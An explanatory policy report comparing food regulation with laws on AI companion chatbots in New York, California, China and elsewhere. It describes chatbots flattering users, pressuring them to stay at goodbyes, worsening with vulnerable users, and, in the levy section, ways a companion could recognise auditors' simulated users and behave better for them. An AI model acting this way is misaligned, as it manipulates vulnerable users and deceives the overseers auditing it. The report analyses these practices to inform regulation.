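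The United States began by requiring packaged foods to list trans fat from January 2006, and many companies removed it so that they could print "0 g". The FDA estimates that average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012, a drop of 78%, well before the national ban. Labelling contributed much to this drop, as did local bans and bad publicity. But the rule also let companies print "0 g" on products with less than 0.5 grams per serving, so someone who ate four servings of such a snack could take in nearly 2 grams.

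Restaurant food has no such label, so New York City phased in a ban on all but traces of artificial trans fat in restaurants in 2007 and 2008. Sonia Angell and colleagues collected receipts from lunchtime customers at fast-food chains before and after the ban. Trans fat per purchase fell by 2.4 grams, while saturated fat rose by only 0.55 grams, so restaurants had not simply replaced one harmful fat with another.

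In 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and most uses had to end by June 2018. Canada and the European Union have since imposed limits, though Australia has not.

Several studies have looked for an effect on heart disease by comparing places that acted early with places that did not:

- Brandon Restrepo and Matthias Rieger estimate that Denmark's limit prevented about 14 cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people a year, relative to a weighted average of similar countries.
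- They estimate that restaurant bans in New York City and nearby counties prevented about 13 deaths per 100,000 a year, or 4.5% of cardiovascular deaths.
- Eric Brandt and colleagues found that hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke fell by a further 6.2% in New York counties with bans than in those without, at least three years after the bans began.

The number of lives saved is much less certain than the fall in trans fat intake. Heart disease was already declining because of better drugs and less smoking, and New York City was also campaigning against smoking at the time, so these estimates could give the bans too much credit. Estimates of the harm from trans fat also vary widely. A 2006 review by Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues found that an extra 2% of calories from trans fat raised the risk of coronary heart disease by 23%. O'Neill cites a more recent analysis, designed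 to be conservative, that put the increase in risk at just over 3% and rated the evidence as weak.

Trans fat was unusually easy to remove. Inspectors can check compliance with a laboratory test. Other oils worked nearly as well, and few customers noticed the difference. Once the bans applied to everyone, no restaurant could gain by switching back to the cheaper oil. Sugar and salt are easy to measure too, but removing them from a biscuit or a soup is more likely to spoil the taste. Texture is even harder to regulate because there is no single substance to ban.

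### Advertising to children

Some governments restrict how companies promote food instead of what they put in it. Quebec has banned commercial advertising to children under 13 since 1980. Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis compared families who mainly saw Quebec media with those who also saw advertising from elsewhere, and compared families with and without children. They estimate that the ban made affected families 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. The data end in 1992, before children had the internet.

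Chile's rules had a larger measured effect on what children see than on what they eat. Francesca Dillman Carpentier and colleagues estimate that, within about a year, preschoolers saw 44% fewer television advertisements for foods over the legal limits, and adolescents saw 58% fewer. Many of the remaining advertisements ran during programmes for general audiences, which children also watch, so in 2018 Chile banned television advertising for these foods from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

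Britain followed with a similar rule on January 5, 2026. Companies can't advertise less healthy food on television before 9 p.m. or pay to advertise it online at any time. The ban covers products that fall into one of 13 categories, such as sweets, crisps and pizza, and fail a nutrition test. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and so are posters.

The government expects the ban to remove 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, or roughly 1.4 calories a day for each of Britain's about 14 million children. The reduction could be larger for children who see a lot of advertising, but researchers will struggle to detect such a small average effect.

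Companies can also legally avoid the ban, because it covers only advertisements in which people can identify a specific less healthy product. A burger chain can still use its logo, restaurants and jingle, as long as it doesn't show a burger that fails the test. The government wrote this exemption into law in 2025 after the industry complained that draft guidance might restrict brand advertising.

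The exemption may undo much of the benefit. Emma Boyland of the University of Liverpool and colleagues showed 240 children aged 7 to 15 five minutes of advertisements for either unhealthy food or things other than food. After the food advertisements, children ate about 130 more calories over a snack and lunch. Advertisements that showed only the brand had as much effect as those that showed the product. The trial measured only same-day eating, so it cannot show whether children later ate less to compensate.

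### Lawsuits against food makers

Lawsuits could also change food by making companies pay for harm, but so far none has established that a company is liable for designing ultra-processed food to be overeaten. In December 2024 Bryce Martinez, who had developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by age 16, filed suit in Pennsylvania against 11 large food companies. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in August 2025 because it did not identify which products had caused his illnesses.

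Individual plaintiffs will find this hard to prove, because they have usually eaten hundreds of products from many companies over many years, and most of the research concerns whole diets. San Francisco's lawsuit of December 2025 argues instead that the companies created a public nuisance, which lets the city argue about costs to the public without tracing one person's illness to one product. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a federal court recently sent a public nuisance case, apparently this one, back to a California state court, where it is still pending.

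The firm expects lawyers in such cases to cite the new federal definition. It could help a plaintiff show that a product is ultra-processed, but the companies can answer with the government's statement that this does not make the product harmful.

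## Companion chatbot laws and their first results

American states began regulating AI companions in 2025, and twelve had passed laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). As of December 2026, the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Since that count, New York and California have each enacted a second, stricter law to protect children. More states may follow, since lawmakers in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

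The earliest laws mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when a user mentions suicide. Newer laws also restrict how a companion behaves.

| Law | In force | Reminders and time limits | Rule on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 2025 | AI notice at the start and every 3 hours | None |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Break reminder every 3 hours for known minors | None |
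| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Break reminder after 2 hours | No "excessively catering" to users |
| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | None | No flattery or sycophancy towards minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | 1 hour per session and 2 hours a day for minors | No excessive praise or flattery of minors |

### Disclosure, reminders and crisis protocols

All twelve states require companies to disclose that a companion is an AI system. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is an AI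 system and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

Few conversations last long enough to trigger these reminders. Someone who chats with a companion for half an hour six times a day spends three hours with it, but no single session is long enough to trigger the three-hour reminder or China's two-hour one.

The twelve states also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as reproduced by Public.Law, makes it illegal to offer a companion without such a protocol. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if a user keeps talking about suicide after a referral.

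Starting in July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. SB 243, as published in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), doesn't require them to report how many users they have or what happened after a referral. A rise in referrals could therefore mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's first companion chatbot law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day and go to a suicide prevention fund. Under California's first law, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

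An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law has no such clause. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

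### New York's twelve banned features

Steyer was much happier with New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. Steyer called it the strongest law of its kind in the country, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars companies from providing minors with a chatbot that does any of the following:

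- suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presents replies as its own opinions or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user or is sycophantic
- raises the user's emotions unprompted
- uses personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
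- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has prohibited by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy or isolation, or discourages the user from seeking help
- optimises engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

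Most of the first eight banned features are forms of relationship-seeking or sycophancy, so New York has in effect banned companionship as a product for minors. Engagement optimization remains legal as long as it doesn't override a guardrail or rely on another banned feature. A company could still A/B test versions of a bland chatbot on teenagers and keep the one that produced the longest sessions.

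The law also covers far more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, with exceptions for customer service, workplace tools, and research or technical assistants that can't discuss anything else. A general assistant such as ChatGPT will therefore have to behave differently with a 16-year-old, even one who only wants help with an essay.

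The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, opposed an earlier version on these grounds, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a student asks whether a poem is any good, an honest compliment could look like both flattery and a personal opinion.

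That uncertainty could be expensive, because penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose that a company sends a million replies a day to minors in New York and one in a thousand contains some flattery. If a court counted each of those replies as a violation, the maximum penalty would be:

1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million a day

A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but the company could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot colder than the law intends, or by excluding minors. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

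The evidence for the individual bans is uneven. The main trials of warm and flattering chatbots had adult participants, so their results may not apply to children. The limit on memory has some support from Bhattacharjee's finding that giving models a profile of the user makes them agree more when they shouldn't. But the statute makes no exception for safety, so read literally, it would stop a chatbot from connecting a child's distress today with something the child said about self-harm last week. California's new law includes a safety exception.

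### California's time limits and design rules

California's SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents say ChatGPT coached him. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026.

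The law sets defaults for minors that only a parent can change. They switch off push notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The daily limit covers all the companions that one company runs, but a child who reaches it can move to another company's app. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a limit on each service can discourage addictive design, but only if it is low enough to matter, and many children may never reach two hours a day.

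Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. The statute's list, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. It also includes discouraging breaks, which seems to cover most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. It is less clear whether this covers a companion that promises one more thing as a child leaves.

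California's wording gives companies more room than New York's. It covers only praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", and a company that made reasonable efforts does not break the rule because of one bad reply. Neither state sets a measurable limit on flattery, so companies can't check compliance the way a food company in Chile can measure the sugar in a cereal to find out whether it needs a label. In California, chatbot companies have to guess how a court will interpret "excessive".

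If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The statute lets the company choose at this stage, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents. Once a company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable.

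The new law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes the disclosure and break reminders that SB 243 requires for known minors. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but the replacement duties don't begin until July 1, 2027.

### Age checks

Most of the twelve state laws counted in September apply their stricter duties for minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. This gives companies little reason to find out users' ages. Colorado and Georgia instead require companies to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age, although in Georgia the effort need only be proportionate to the risk of sexual content.

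New York's S9051B reverses the incentive by letting a company offer the banned features only if it has checked that the user is an adult. Adults who refuse to be checked will get the restricted version. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" isn't enough. Companies must offer at least two methods of checking, including one that does not need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must then delete the information.

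In California, a company must either determine each user's age or apply most of the child protections to everyone. It will normally rely on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, based on the age someone entered when setting up the device. This is more private than an ID check but easier to get around, since a child may have a parent's old phone that was set up with the parent's age.

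### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing or substantially changing a companion, a company covered by California's SB 1119 must assess the risks to children, document how it tested for them and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor must examine the company's compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a high-level summary, but the full report stays confidential, and the attorney general can get it only for cause.

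OpenAI might have benefited from such an assessment before it released the overly flattering HH version of ChatGPT. The assessment covers compliance and risk before release, but the law does not require a company to publish how its users fare afterwards.

The audits will also miss most dedicated companion makers, because companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The companion apps in Gadget Review's count earned far less than $500 million combined. The first audits will therefore mainly cover the large makers of general assistants. The exemption spares small companies a heavy cost, but they ran some of the apps with the most manipulative farewells.

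### China's rules and the withdrawal of user-made characters

China's rules cover adults as well as children. Five government agencies published them on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the rules took effect on July 15. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction." Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are excluded if they don't offer it.

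Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that Article 8 bars companies from "excessively catering to users" in ways that cause dependence or damage real relationships. Companies also cannot offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to provide other humanlike services to children under 14. If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must prominently remind them that the replies come from AI. The Hong Kong China News Agency adds that companies may not make replacing social contact or inducing addiction a goal of their service. This rule comes closer than either American law to banning engagement optimization, though a regulator would need internal documents or test results to prove what a company's goal was.

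The first visible result came before the rules took effect, when ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen decided to withdraw user-created chatbot characters (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao also suspended such features.

The rules mostly led large companies to remove products instead of reformulating them. Removal is easier for a company whose general assistant has other uses than for the maker of an app such as Maoxiang, which sells little else. There seem to be no published figures on whether people who lost a character stopped using companions, moved to a dedicated app or spent more time with friends.

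### European and federal action

The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This could cover an extreme companion but probably not ordinary flattery. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with parental consent from 13. The European Commission had scheduled a Digital Fairness Act, aimed partly at addictive design, for late 2026. Any proposal would still need approval from Parliament and national governments.

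The United States has no federal companion law either. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but his December 2025 executive order, which seeks to override state AI laws, proposes exempting those on child safety.

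In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their chatbots affect children. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement. The inquiry collects information and does not by itself impose any duty, but it could uncover A/B test results that the companies have never published.

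### Do reminders work?

There seem to be no published outcome data for any of these laws. Nobody has shown that New York's required reminders, the oldest of these measures, have changed how long people chat, how attached they become or how they feel. The stricter American laws have not yet taken effect.

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI system but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This is plausible but untested. The participants in Kirk's trial knew they were talking to an AI system, and their distress at losing it still rose over the month. Knowing this evidently is not enough to prevent attachment, though a well-timed reminder might do more.

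The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminders could do harm. In their view, people who seek out a companion already know what it is, so they learn nothing from the reminder. Someone who is isolated could feel more alone after being told repeatedly that their one source of support is not a person. The researchers did not test this argument in a trial.

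Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when told a reply came from AI. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Feeling heard explained most of the loneliness relief in De Freitas's experiment, so reminding users that a companion is an AI could plausibly reduce that relief, though the evidence from these labeling experiments is indirect.

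But these experiments compared people who thought they were hearing from a human with people who knew they were not. Companion users are already in the second group, so a reminder may reduce their comfort less than the labels did in the experiments. If a user does lose some comfort, they may be better off if it leads them to call a friend, but may not be if they have nobody to call.

A company could test the effect of reminders by randomly assigning adult users to see one every three hours, every half hour or only at the start, then measuring their loneliness and contact with other people over several months. In New York, it could test more reminders than the law requires, but not fewer.

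### Break prompts, time limits and age checks elsewhere

Break prompts have a longer record in other products, where their effects are small. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. About 1% of the sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there, compared with about 0.1% before the site introduced the message. OpenAI and other companies already show break reminders in long chats but do not seem to have published data on whether the reminders work.

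How well a time limit works depends on how easily users can get past it. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. NPR reported in 2024 that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents made public through a lawsuit. California's limit should be stronger if the company knows the user is a child, because only a parent can change it.

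Strict limits can fail too. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data did not show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall in heavy gaming among children. Children could also have played on a parent's account, as they could with companion apps.

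The best evidence on whether age checks send users to other sites comes from pornography. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in American states that had begun to require age verification. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24%. Searches are only a rough guide to use, and the data don't separate children from adults who disliked showing ID. Still, if large companies comply with New York's law and small foreign companion apps do not, some teenagers may move to apps with fewer protections.

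### Liability and the Character.AI settlements

People can also sue a company over harm that no companion law covers. The best-known case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, writing that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech.

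The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so Axios makes the outcome sound more settled than it was when it summarises it as courts treating the chatbot as a product and not as protected speech.

In January 2026 Character.AI settled this and several other cases brought by families, before any jury could decide whether the app had caused a death or an appeal court could rule on the speech question. The settlements show that such claims can cost a company money, but the terms are not public, so it is hard to say how strong a deterrent they are.

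In October 2026, eight states instead sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. Under these laws, a state can try to show that a company's practices were unfair or deceptive, and may not need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. San Francisco's case against food companies has a similar advantage.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

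Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech matters for the new statutes as well as for lawsuits. One argument for protection is that the replies express choices made by the people who trained the chatbot. Another is that users have a right to receive information and ideas, whoever or whatever produces them. The arguments against protection are that no person chooses or intends a particular reply, and that a law against a manipulative feature may regulate how a product works more than what anyone says.

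Even if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, some duties would be easier to defend than others. A short notice that a chatbot is not human is factual and hard to dispute, much like New York City's salt symbol. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites also supports rules against sexual material for minors.

New York's bans on opinions and flattery are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because they depend on what the chatbot says. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. New York could answer that a companion differs from a game because it adapts to one child and can exploit that child's trust. California's time limits may be safer because they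 apply whatever the chatbot says, but they still restrict how long a child can receive lawful speech.

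## Which food policies could work for AI companions

Trans fat was unusually easy to regulate, and companions are likely to be much harder. Five questions help predict whether a policy would work:

1. Can a regulator measure the harmful property for each product? If not, companies don't know what to change.
2. Can companies reduce it cheaply? If not, they will pay the tax, accept the label or fight the rule.
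3. Will users switch to something the policy doesn't cover?
4. Is the user's problem a mistaken belief or a lack of self-control? A label can correct a belief, but someone who already knows the facts may need a limit or a different product.
5. Does harm vary widely between users? If so, a uniform rule burdens many people in order to help a few.

### How companions differ from food as a target

A can of cola contains the same amount of sugar whoever drinks it, while a companion adapts to each user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine general chatbots, for a total of 810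 conversations. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also behaved worse as conversations went on, so a test of one reply to one kind of user would miss much of the risk.

A company can reformulate a companion cheaply and overnight because it needs no new ingredients or machinery, but it can reverse the change just as quickly after an inspection. The change can also hurt people, as it did at Replika. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) said "the character was dead" after a model update.

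The harmful property of an AI companion is also harder to define than grams of sugar, as the state rules on flattery show. Time spent is easy to measure, but long use can be good for the user, and a strong habit doesn't prove harm either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

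People can use open-weight models to avoid almost any rule. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, adjust its personality and run it privately, as Kirk's team did when they steered Llama towards warmth. Most users won't go to that trouble, but the developer of a small foreign app could do it for them.

Regulators have one advantage over food inspectors because they can test a chatbot automatically and at scale. In Weilnhammer's study, another language model scored the replies. Its ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The model was therefore about as reliable a judge as a clinician, though neither correlation is high. The study used simulated users designed to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often real users encounter them. No conversation lasted more than ten turns, whereas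 someone may use a companion for months.

### How much digital use reflects poor self-control

Nobody has measured the internality from AI companions, and the nearest estimate is for social media. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use (summarised in *Digital addiction*, 2026). Allcott also helped develop the formula for the best soda tax.

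The experiment tested two interventions. One paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They cut their use by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

The other intervention let people set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of people used them, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who could easily stick to their plans would have little reason to pay for limits.

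Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Allcott and colleagues put the average harm at a small amount, $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day. That comes to about $20.3 billion a year across all American users, but people can use something too much and still be much better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that each social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in net value.

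These figures may not carry over to companions. The researchers recruited volunteers, all 18 or older, through Facebook advertisements during the pandemic. They also guided people through setting their limits, so an option in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. A companion maker could repeat the experiment by offering users binding limits and measuring how many accept, how much their use falls and what they would pay.

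The experiment also suggests how to distinguish an engaging feature from one that exploits poor self-control. Both raise use, but Allcott and colleagues point out that people choosing in advance would want to keep the first and avoid the second. A company could ask users in the morning whether they want their companion to promise "one more thing" when they say goodnight. If most decline but keep talking when the companion does it, the feature works against their plans.

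Sycophancy more often works because users mistakenly believe the chatbot is objective. In Cheng's experiment, people described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one. A label might therefore help with flattery but do little about manipulative farewells, which work mainly by making people curious in the moment.

### A levy on minutes or on pressure to stay

Britain's sugar levy changed recipes because a company could avoid it by removing sugar. Most digital taxes that governments have tried or considered give companies less reason to change their products.

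Chicago charges social media companies 50 cents for each user above the first 100,000, regardless of how the platform treats them. *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (Reed, 2026) reports that the city now expects to raise $49.2 million in 2026 instead of $31 million. Britain's levy, by contrast, raised less than half its forecast because so many drinks were no longer subject to it. Illinois has passed a similar charge per user and a 10% tax on receipts from targeted advertising.

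The IRL Act is the bill closest to the British levy. It would tax the advertising revenue of very large social media companies, but a company could avoid the tax by turning off its recommendation algorithm, according to Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy Introduces Landmark IRL Act Proposal To Combat Social Isolation* (2026). MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Social Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) reports that the rates would run from 10% to 50%. The bill targets social media, so it would not apply to a companion that earns its money from subscriptions.

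Others have proposed taxing time itself. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, build on a formula by Carnovale and Ramirez in which a platform pays for each user's time above a threshold:

tax = rate × total minutes above the threshold, added up over all users

Belgroun and colleagues would add a charge for sending too many notifications. They knew of no country that had adopted such a tax. Uganda taxed social media in 2018, but it charged users instead of companies, and the tax was meant more to silence critics than to protect anyone.

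*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists no tax on engagement. The closest is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Like Philadelphia's soda tax, which applies to every ounce of regular or diet soda, it would depend on volume, regardless of what was in the product.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of what to tax matters. Suppose that two free companion apps each earn 0.25 cents a minute from advertising, which is 15 cents an hour. The first, Helper, leaves its users better off and nearly always lets them go when they say goodbye. The second, Detainer, answers half of all goodbyes with pressure to stay, and would lose a quarter of its use if it stopped. The government considers two levies:

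- a levy on minutes, at 0.1 cents for each minute of use
- a levy on pressure, at 2 cents per user per month for each percentage point of audited goodbyes that the app meets with pressure

| Per user per month | Helper | Detainer now | Detainer without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Goodbyes met with pressure | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Advertising income | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
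| Levy on minutes | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.60 |
| Income after levy on minutes | $1.50 | $1.20 | $0.90 |
| Levy on pressure | $0.04 | $1.00 | $0.04 |
| Income after levy on pressure | $2.46 | $1.00 | $1.46 |

Helper pays more than Detainer under the levy on minutes. Detainer also still has a reason to keep pressing people, since stopping would cost it 30 cents per user. Reversing that would take a levy above 0.25 cents a minute, and then Helper would lose money on every minute too. Under the levy on pressure, Helper pays almost nothing, and Detainer is 46 cents better off if it stops pressing people.

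Taxing only long use, as Carnovale and Ramirez propose, would spare most of Helper's users, but also most of Detainer's, because they average only 27 minutes a day. If Helper charged a flat subscription instead of showing advertisements, extra minutes would bring it no income, so even a small levy on minutes would give it a reason to cut conversations that people value.

Companies could game either levy. With a levy on minutes above a threshold, a company could split its companion into several apps so that few users reached the threshold on any of them. Belgroun and colleagues think even this might help a little, since switching apps gives people a natural point to stop. With a levy on pressure, Detainer could:

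- create suspense just before the user is likely to leave, instead of after the goodbye
- let the user go, then send a notification five minutes later
- press only users with months of history, if auditors test only new accounts
- recognise the auditors' simulated users and treat them better than real ones

Auditors could respond by testing notifications and keeping some accounts active for months. They would also have to vary their simulated users and compare the results with samples of real conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited, but none of the companies' taxes depended on the results.

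Britain's experience is also a reason to avoid tiers. Drinks makers cut sugar to just below the thresholds, and companion makers could do the same with pressure. An app near a threshold could also land in the wrong tier by chance. If an audit of 200 goodbyes finds pressure in 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. With a charge per percentage point, an error within that margin would change Detainer's bill by at most 14 cents per user. Testing 2,000 goodbyes would cut the margin to about 2 points.

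Two problems would remain. No one knows how much harm a pressured goodbye does, so the government would be guessing at the rate. And in the United States, courts might strike down the levy. *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, is challenging both Illinois taxes, arguing that they single out certain speakers. Techdirt's *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026) cites a Supreme Court decision against a Minnesota tax aimed at newspapers. A levy that depends on what a chatbot replies could be even more vulnerable to that objection.

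### Warning labels and ratings

Chile's labels worked best on cereals whose calories people had underestimated. A label on a companion could likewise help if users underestimate how often it flatters or pressures them. Researchers could check whether they do by asking users to guess how often an app does this and comparing the guesses with an audit's findings.

Belgroun and colleagues propose a broader rating called the AI-Score, modelled on the Nutri-Score grades in French supermarkets. An app would get an A if it respects people's time and does not play on their emotions, and an E if it is manipulative, secretive and likely to be addictive. The score would combine features such as session limits, clear consent, autoplay and hidden tracking. It could encourage companies to improve their apps, but a company could also use better privacy settings to offset manipulative farewells. Scoring each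 feature separately would make the rating harder to game.

A single grade also can't describe a product that treats users differently. Weilnhammer's results suggest that a companion could deserve a good grade for most people and a bad one for someone with mania. A label could report the companion's worst result across several kinds of simulated user, but most readers would then see a warning about a risk they don't face.

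A factual label, such as "In 50% of test goodbyes, this app pressed users to stay," would probably be easier to defend in an American court than a general health warning. Minnesota requires social media companies to show mental health warnings on their login pages, and NetChoice argues that this makes the companies "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*.

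### Banned features

The trans fat bans worked because a cheap substitute existed. AI companions also have a substitute for manipulative goodbyes, since a plain farewell costs nothing to write. The app Flourish already used one in every test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that manipulation is a design choice that companions can do without. The change is technically easy, but a company that earns money from the extra minutes users spend in the app would still lose income. A ban would also apply to its competitors, so they would not gain an advantage.

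The Addictive Design Act, a bill introduced by Representative Becca Balint in July 2026, takes a wider approach. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies could owe up to $5,000 per affected minor for offering minors chatbots with features such as typing bubbles, avatars or memory of personal information. An inspector could easily check for these features, but they are not necessarily harmful, and memory did not make the chatbot more likeable or engaging in Kirk's trial of adults.

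Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. Emotional intimacy is closer to what worries critics of AI companions, but it is much harder to test for, and many users want it. Critics of the proposal have called it "Orwellian".

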